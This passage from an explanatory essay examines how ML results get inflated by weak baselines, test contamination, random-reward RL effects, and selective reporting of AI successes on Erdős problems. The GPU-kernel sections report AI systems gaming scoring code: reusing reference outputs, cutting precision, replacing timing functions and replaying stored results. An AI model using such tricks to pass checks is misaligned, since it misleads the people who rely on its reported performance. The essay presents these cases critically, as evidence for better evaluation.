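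Qiu and colleagues suspected the opposite error in the Stanford results, that Muon's advantage had shrunk with model size because researchers tuned Muon less well on larger models. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model becomes wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo all stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

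This doesn't prove that the Stanford group made that mistake, since they fitted Muon's learning rate to each model size. A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again measured an advantage of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a variant called Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each adjustment to it, kept an advantage of 20 to 30%.

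Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this improvement in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*. They measured how far each step of Hyperball turned the weights, and changed ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step to match. This reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour, including its slow start and later lead. They concluded that Hyperball mainly changes the size of the steps and doesn't find better directions. If they are right, a better learning-rate schedule could recover some of the speedup that ordinary Muon lost at 1.2 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues were partly correct.

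### Results from larger models

The strongest reason to take Muon seriously is that developers have used it to train very large models. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a variant called MuonClip. Moonshot's earlier experiments, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, had suggested that Muon was twice as fast as AdamW. K2 shows that Muon works at a large scale, but it doesn't confirm the twofold speedup, because no version of K2 trained with AdamW has been published for comparison.

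In July 2026, NVIDIA published direct comparisons of Muon and SOAP with AdamW, on models with up to 72 billion parameters trained on one to three trillion tokens (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. On a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the same batch size, Muon averaged 82.5% on mathematics benchmarks and AdamW 79.7%, while both averaged 62.2% on coding. On the 72-billion-parameter model, where Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's, Muon did better on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but worse on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

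The main advantage of Muon and SOAP over AdamW came with very large batches. They trained stably with up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW's results got worse as the batches grew. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, so an optimizer that works well with them can be valuable even if it saves few tokens.

Khona and colleagues used the same learning rate across optimizers and rescaled Muon's adjustments to match the typical size of AdamW's, rather than searching for the best rate for each. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the Stanford study had found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The error could favor either optimizer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this kind of matching is wrong for Muon as models get wider, in which case the NVIDIA tests may have understated Muon's performance.

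Which optimizer is better also depends on whether one wants to save data or time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models, using a single chip. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language by their measure of loss over the whole run, because the standard Muon program spent more than half its time on the optimizer's own calculations. Good implementations reduce this overhead to less than 10% on larger models.

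Akhtar and colleagues also found that Muon suffered more when they could try only a few settings. A model with a lower loss after pretraining also may not be better after further training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon.

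Together, these studies show that Muon does need fewer tokens than AdamW to reach a given loss. For models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters, the speedup over a well-tuned AdamW is probably between 1.1 and 1.4, and the careful comparisons do not support a factor of 2. It is unclear whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters now looks doubtful. The NVIDIA results count against it, although they come from much longer training than the prediction assumed. Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the Hyperball version of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although they had picked the settings for both optimizers by hand.

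### Older re-evaluations and a new count

Researchers had found weak baselines in other fields much earlier. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong et al., 2009) examined ten years of papers on searching collections of text. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, many statistically significant, but there was little sign that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original competitions on those collections. A new method could therefore beat its baseline without beating the best older systems, so readers could not add up the gains from successive papers to estimate overall progress.

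In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple rules of thumb often beat six of those. In 2020 Musgrave and colleagues retested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together. They compared the methods under equal conditions and found that the improvements reported over several years were marginal.

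In 2020, Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning, the removal of parameters from a trained network. About half compared their method with at most one other pruning method, so it was hard to tell which methods were best. In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed for optimizers at the time.

Researchers usually do such studies because they already suspect a problem, so the results don't show how common weak baselines are in general. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) gives a broader count for one field, graph learning, which makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a significantly better result in another paper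 that was already available.

This percentage exaggerates the problem. The collection contains about 31 results per paper. If a paper made 30 fair comparisons, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly too low by luck, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one such result. Ritzert did not correct for this. The better result may also be the highest of several published ones, in which case luck has probably inflated it (the winner's curse). The program may also have sometimes combined results from incompatible tests.

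Other figures from the same study are more convincing. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were below the best value already published for the same method, far more than the 2.5% in that example. The gaps were often large, too. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have at least halved the distance between the baseline and the best known method.

Some papers' methods would also have looked worse against a simpler baseline. In 57.3% of the papers, every graph method scored lower on the Cornell dataset than the best known result from a plain network that ignores the links. Baselines were less often out of date on the Open Graph Benchmark, a set of datasets with a public leaderboard where authors can easily look up the best earlier scores.

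### Machine learning as a tool for science

In the natural sciences, a new machine learning method often competes with a conventional program that experts have improved for decades. Machine learning researchers may not know the best version of that program. Conventional programs can also usually trade accuracy for speed, so comparing running times alone is not enough.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism*, reviewed attempts to solve the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases with machine learning. They held that a fair comparison should be between solutions of equal accuracy or equal running time, and should use a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Those 60 articles did not show that their methods were faster than a good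 conventional program, though some of the methods may still be faster.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence of widespread reporting bias. Some failures are never published, and published articles may leave out tests that went badly. Weak baselines produce more apparent successes and reporting bias hides many of the remaining failures, so even someone who reads every published article will get too favourable an impression.

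A study from October 2026 measured how much a better baseline can change a result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, looked at programs that decide where to put material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. The conventional approach improves a design step by step and calculates at each step how it bends under load. Optimize Any Topology (OAT), a neural network, generates a finished design directly. Yang and Wang corrected the comparison in stages:

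| Comparison | OAT's speedup |
|---|---|
| Times reported in the original article | 134 |
| Both original programs, rerun on the same workstation | 78.6 |
| An efficient version of the same conventional algorithm | 18.6 |
| The efficient version, stopped once its design was as stiff as OAT's | 3.47 |

Using the efficient version reduced the speedup by a factor of about 4, and requiring equal quality reduced it by a further factor of about 5. Every part of the efficient version was available before OAT came out, so OAT's inventors could have used it. The last figure somewhat favors the conventional program, because Yang and Wang chose its stopping point after seeing the results. However, OAT's time covers only generating a design, not training the network.

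OAT still did better, but the second method that Yang and Wang studied in detail was slower than the conventional program at equal stiffness on all six two-dimensional problems. They also reran six methods from a random sample of articles. Two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one was slower, and two could not be compared fairly.

The sample contained 28 claims about speed. Language models judged that 8 of these (29%) lacked evidence that the designs were equally good, while Yang and Wang counted 11 (39%). Both percentages are well below the 79% for fluid equations, but they don't account for inefficient baselines.

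### Letting a language model build the baseline

Building a good baseline for an unfamiliar scientific problem takes time, and reviewers rarely do it. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build them. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles that presented deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts to write a program that learned from the training data and ran for at most 30 minutes, without a GPU or a pretrained network.

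They measured the result as simple baseline strength (SBS):

SBS = (M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_DL − M_trivial).

M_auto is the automatic baseline's score, M_DL is the deep learning method's published score, and M_trivial is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the most common answer. An SBS of 0 means the automatic baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and an SBS of 1 means it matches the published method.

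Ellington and colleagues took the median of the attempts on each task, which avoids inflating the score by reporting only the best one. Across the 36 tasks, the median SBS was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The automatic baseline equalled or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The SBS was below 50% on six tasks, all of which required the program to work from raw sequences or molecular structures, but the baselines did well on several other tasks of that kind.

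A simple baseline can have a high SBS and still make many more mistakes than the published method. Suppose a trivial predictor is right 50% of the time, the simple baseline 97% and the published method 99%. The baseline achieves 47 of the method's 49 percentage points of improvement over the trivial predictor, so its SBS is 96%, but it makes three times as many mistakes as the method. Ellington and colleagues warn that SBS depends on the choice of trivial predictor and that equal increases in SBS may not be equally useful.

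The baselines were not always simple, either. The instructions asked only for a reasonable model, and 47 of the 157 usable programs used PyTorch, a neural network library. A high SBS therefore suggests that a task didn't need the published method's special design, but it doesn't show that the task could be done without a neural network.

Ellington and colleagues state other limits. They studied only prediction tasks with public data, from a small group of journals, and used only one language model. Their reconstructed tasks may differ from the originals, and they compared the baselines with published scores without rerunning the deep learning methods. The task documentation available to the language model often included the published score, though not the test answers, and the model may have been trained on the data or the articles.

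In a smaller experiment on nine tasks, the median SBS was 88% when the model had both the article's text and the training data. It stayed above 80% without the text but fell to 17% without the training data, so the model was probably learning from the data and not just remembering the answers.

The comparison is more useful to authors and reviewers when the baseline does well than when it does badly. If a program that runs for half an hour matches a new method on the same test, the article needs better evidence that its method makes predictions more accurate. If the program does much worse, that may only be because the language model built a poor baseline.

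## How test scores rise without the ability they are meant to measure

A comparison can use a strong baseline and plenty of seeds and still mislead, because a method can earn a higher score without getting better at the task. The test answers may have leaked into the training data, which is known as contamination. The model may have learned the answer format that the scoring program expects, or some other quirk of one test. Or a program may have exploited a fault in the scoring code. Each of these leaves different signs in a paper, and a different check exposes it:

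| Cause | What a reader sees in the paper | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaked answers** | High scores on an old public test, with low scores or none on newer ones | Questions newer than the training data; giving the model half a question to see if it can finish it |
| **Format and quirks** | A large gain from a low starting score, often with one family of models | Rescoring the starting model with better prompts; repeating the training on other models |
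| **Faulty scoring code** | A few enormous gains beside a modest typical one | Reading the winning programs; rerunning them on new inputs with separate scoring code |

Even a small leak can matter. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 photographs in Mara's bird test were also in her training data. A program that names 80% of unfamiliar birds correctly, and all of the leaked ones, would score 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 100 = 80.8%. The leak would add 0.8 points, while her zoom added at most 0.2. Anyone who reran her code on the same data would get the same extra 0.8 points.

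### Leakage in the sciences

Contamination is one form of leakage, which occurs when a model learns from information it would not have in real use. For example, scans of the same patient may end up in both the training and test data, or a model that forecasts events may learn from records made after those events.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals show that leakage occurs in many fields, but not what share of papers it affects, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

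Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Researchers in that area believed that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Every paper that claimed this contained leakage, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. They point out that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. They propose that authors fill in a model info sheet, a form with questions about each type of leakage.

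### Training with random rewards

In 2025 several papers reported that language models got better at mathematics with hardly any correct feedback. These papers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this reward with much worse ones. One experiment gave every attempt a 50% chance of a reward, whatever the answer was. Another rewarded answers that matched a common wrong answer, and a third rewarded any answer inside the box that the model's instructions asked for. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

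The same rewards usually failed on two other model families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes lowered their scores. Shao and colleagues reported this themselves and warned researchers to test new rewards on several kinds of model. They also retried two methods from other papers, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards the model's most common answer. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others.

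The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME'24, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME'25, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Even the largest change amounts to little more than one question on this 30-question test, which is well within the noise between seeds.

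### The dispute over the starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated the model's score before training. They compared the starting scores with figures from Qwen's makers and from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who had used a standard procedure and measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. They suspected that the low starting scores came from mistakes in reading the model's answers, unsuitable temperatures, limits on answer length, and prompts without worked examples.

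The higher starting score changes the results considerably, if the scores after training stay the same:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Common wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards then produce less than half the gain from correct ones, instead of about three quarters, and rewarding the box alone produces none.

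A reader of the critique objected that 49% was believable, since Qwen's makers had reported only 55.4% for this model, even with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not the 500 questions in MATH-500, and that two other papers had also measured about 64% on MATH-500.

The reader's stronger objection was that a better testing procedure might also raise the trained model's score, perhaps by the same 15 points, and leave the gain intact. Checking this would require scoring both models in the same way, but Chandak and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, the trained models were not public. They answered that their main point was narrower. If different test settings alone can raise accuracy, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. A full 15 points for the trained model also seems unlikely, because it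 would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86%, above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the version Qwen's makers had trained to follow instructions.

Later experiments support the critics' claim that the starting score was fragile. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same group as the original paper, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found one reason. The usual test wraps each question in a chat template, the layout of a conversation with an assistant, which the base model had not encountered in its original training. The model scored much higher without the template, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to that level.

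The 49.4% score probably measured the model accurately under one prompt, but it was a poor baseline for a claim about reasoning.

### Why random rewards had any effect

Learning the format doesn't fully explain the result, because a random reward contains no information about the format either. One explanation involves the training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each problem. It then makes every token in answers with above-average rewards more likely, and every token in answers with below-average rewards less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out over time.

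However, GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% either way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such boost. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time.

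Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this with two algorithms that do not limit the changes in this way. With both, random rewards left the score flat, and only correct rewards improved it. With GRPO, random rewards raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another, so a higher score after a single training run is weak evidence that random rewards help in general.

Shao and colleagues thought GRPO was strengthening the model's habit of writing out solutions as computer code, which it could not run. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. But the increase in code explains only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% code would have lifted the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and code in every answer would have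 lifted it only to 60.9%. The model reached 70.8%, so its answers must also have improved in some other way.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen completed no questions and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included MATH-500 questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and test questions in MATH resemble each other.

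To see what happens without contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the model on those with 5 and 10. Exact answers were too rare for an all-or-nothing reward, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain.

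This experiment is less decisive than the word-completion test, since long sums differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. There is also some evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with spurious rewards also changed Qwen's score sharply on Minerva Math, another set of problems. Yet in the tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen could complete only 0.4% of the Minerva questions when given the first 60% of each. Qwen may have memorised those answers in a form that the completion test misses, or the change in score may have another cause.

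### When random rewards help without leaked answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a study published at ICLR 2026, argue that what matters is whether the model is already good at the task. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

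where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A model with only 2 right answers in 16 attempts has a pass@8 of 77%, so a model can look weak on a single attempt and still have most of the needed ability.

They trained a Qwen and a Llama model with different rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic. One of the tests, the Operation part of KOR-Bench, showed no sign of contamination in either model. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

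| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (logic) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation. Llama's gain also shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen. But the proposed rule does not always hold, since random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of puzzles that Wu, Wang and colleagues consider a poor match for the model. Qwen2.5-7B is also a base model, so some of its large gain on Operation may again come from learning to present its answers properly.

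*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, models and versions of the algorithm. The explanations are also compatible with each other. Whether a model has memorised many answers or can already work them out, it has a strong existing tendency that GRPO can reinforce.

Whichever explanation is right, a gain on MATH-500 from random rewards is no evidence that the model learned new mathematics. Shao and colleagues suggested from the start that training was bringing out abilities the model already had. In their February 2026 revision, they explained the gains mainly by the limits of the GRPO algorithm and warned that such gains may not "reflect genuine capability improvements". Correct rewards did better than random ones in every row of the table above, so these results are no reason to think that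 reinforcement learning itself doesn't work.

### Sakana's faster GPU programs

A program that automatically searches for a high score can find faults in the scoring code that its makers never noticed. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models write and improve kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a median speedup of 1.34 on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Speedup here is the running time of the standard version, written in the PyTorch library, divided by that of the new kernel. But Sakana also advertised speedups of 381 and 147 for two operations.

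A gap this wide between the typical result and the best ones is a reason to read the winning programs. Large speedups can be real if the standard version wastes a lot of work, but they can also mean that the new program skips the work, as many did here. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another system trained on KernelBench, explains the fault in the scoring code. The code ran the standard version first and could then give the new kernel the same memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result could pass the check.

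*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana threw out some early results because the system had reused PyTorch's output. Outsiders later failed to confirm the speedups. The company then apologised, admitted that the system had found a way around the correctness check, and promised a revision.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested Sakana's system on the simplest group of tasks. It found that the published kernels were much worse than Sakana had reported, but that the method could find good ones once the scoring code no longer rewarded bad ones. Sakana had reported a median speedup of 1.13, with 63 kernels at least as fast as PyTorch. When the researchers tested the kernels Sakana had released, the median was 0.82, slower than PyTorch, and only 22 kernels were faster. They then rebuilt the system, fixed the fault in the scoring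 code and ran the search again. The median was 1.10, with 49 faster kernels.

Sakana published its own follow-up in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A later version of the system got an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when the researchers excluded the tasks that a kernel could exploit. They also built a new benchmark that runs each kernel on varied inputs and measures its running time in several ways. The system still reached speedups of up to 2.5 on some of the new benchmark's tasks.

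Better scoring code has not ended the problem. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer GPU benchmark, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other submissions replaced the timing function with one that reported a shorter time, or stored the correct output during the accuracy check and replayed it during the speed test.

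*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes two kernels that appeared to be 61,000 times as fast as PyTorch. They were supposed to apply variants of ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and alters negative ones. The test contained only positive numbers, so the kernels could return their input unchanged and still give correct results. Chen's system caught both because it flags any speedup above 10x for human review. Such a limit is easy to apply, but it would miss a kernel that runs 20% faster by cutting precision, so the other checks are still necessary.

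### Reused tests can still rank models correctly

Cases like these have led some critics to distrust benchmarks altogether. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argued that language models are fitted so closely to popular tests that their scores do not reliably indicate general ability. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the fixed physics questions in SciEval, a science benchmark, but only 26% of freshly generated ones. Fodor also doubted that high scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems, would show real mathematical competence. That doubt now looks mistaken, because AI systems have proved theorems that were open problems, whose answers could not have leaked.

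The best-known evidence against such broad distrust of test scores comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which retested image models on new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Scores fell on both, by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The drop could have three causes. Chance was too small, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images the margin of error was only about one point. Researchers might have fitted their models to the old test images, or the new images might simply have been harder. To tell these two apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If years of reuse had produced false progress, the newer models should have lost more of their lead on the new images. In fact the lead grew. On CIFAR-10, the relation was approximately

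new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

so one extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 on the new one. On ImageNet the factor was 1.11. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the old images and an older design, VGG, 93.0%. On the new ones they scored 95.5% and 84.9%, so a lead of 5.4 points became one of 10.6. Some of this widening is to be expected on a harder test, because strong models bunch together near 100% on an easy one. But it is the opposite of what false progress would produce.

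Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images, so slightly harder images are the most likely cause of the drop. Small leads were still uncertain. The top ImageNet model had led the fourth by only 0.4 points on the original test, and on the new images it fell to third while the fourth rose to first.

This result concerns researchers reusing a test to choose between methods, which affects scores much less than training a model on the test questions. It doesn't show that rankings stay the same when questions leak into training data, especially when only one of the models has seen them. Qwen's lead over Llama on MATH-500 is therefore hard to interpret. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen was also stronger on their newly generated arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, it beat the best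 of 16 attempts by its earlier, untrained version, which Llama never did. Qwen's advantage in mathematics was therefore partly real, even though its MATH-500 score was inflated.

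## What is lost when failed attempts go unreported

A list of theorems that an AI system was the first to prove can mislead if the people who compiled it left out the failed attempts. Even if every proof is correct, the list shows only that the system can solve such problems, not how often it does. New proofs seem a cleaner test than benchmark scores in other ways, because a lucky seed can't make a wrong proof right and there is no baseline to weaken.

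### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved ten open problems in mathematics, and that each attempt cost $300. Without the number of attempts, the announcement fits very different systems:

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Solutions to expect from 50 similar problems | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 | $30,000 |
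| 200 | 5% | 2.5 | $6,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 25 | $600 |

A mathematician with 50 problems of the same kind would probably waste $15,000 on the first system, but could expect the last system to solve half of them for the same money.

The number of tries at each problem also matters, as it did with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. A system with a 2% chance of success on each independent try will solve about 64% of the problems if it gets 50 tries at each. Both percentages are correct, but the first is the success rate for one try and the second is the success rate for 50.

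Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, raised this issue in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Most evidence about AI in mathematics does not come from controlled experiments, as Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), and "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, sort Tao's complaints into four shortcomings:

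- **Reporting bias.** Nobody outside knows which problems the AI attempted, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- **Costs.** Developers often do not disclose the number of attempts or the computing power they used.
- **Human scaffolding.** Mathematicians may have steered the AI towards the answer through their prompts, to an unknown degree.
- **Contamination.** Part or all of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.

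They add a fifth, that different models rarely attempt the same problems. So readers can't tell which model is better, or whether an older one could have found the same proof.

All five affected what people heard about AI and the Erdős problems between October 2025 and the following autumn.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, some famous and many obscure. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on erdosproblems.com, which labels each one "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't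 find one.

One evening that October, Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had solved it. Sawhney told Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, and together they searched for more cases. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that they found lost solutions to nine other problems, plus partial solutions to 11 more.

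The claim became stronger as people at OpenAI repeated it, as the posts quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) show. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are his) by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote of ten problems that were "listed as open", which was accurate but easy to misread. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades".

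Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reported that the other researchers involved also admitted the mistake and that most of the original posts disappeared.

So none of the ten solutions was new. Even a full count of attempts would not have corrected the impression, because readers needed to know that the answers already existed. The progress on other problems also came from the literature. Sawhney and Sellke's chapter lists earlier partial results for ten problems and one corrected misprint, which is probably the eleventh item.

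Finding these papers was still useful, since an expert on the problems had missed them. By February 2026, according to a tally that Tao started, AI tools had helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

### The first new solutions

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, to the best of the pair's knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and said it had happened twice. Problem 397, which AI also "solved" around this time, turned out to be a question from China's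 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the first autonomous solution that Tao confirmed dates from that day.

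Barreto and Price still contributed by choosing the problems and wording their prompts to make each problem seem easier, because they had learned that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved. This may also not have been the first such solution, since Google DeepMind reported four autonomous solutions in December 2025, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

DeepMind did disclose how many problems it had tried. Its team went through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The success rate for new solutions was therefore 0.6%. Counting all 13 as solved by AI would give 1.9%, about three times as high.

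Around the same time, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that included the failures. It showed success rates of 1 to 2%, and most of the successes were on easier problems. Tao warned that people were getting a skewed picture because failures rarely get published, while successes spread widely online.

Research papers give a very different impression from this database. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open, 93 were partly resolved, and the other 521 (73%) were resolved. Reporting bias can't explain the whole gap between 2% and 73%, because many of the papers used newer models and human mathematicians did part of the work. But someone who knew only the papers would badly overestimate how often AI solves the open problems it is given.

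### Nine of 353

In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems", at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Because the announcement included the failures, readers can calculate the success rate, which is 2.5%, though both the 9 and the 353 still need explaining.

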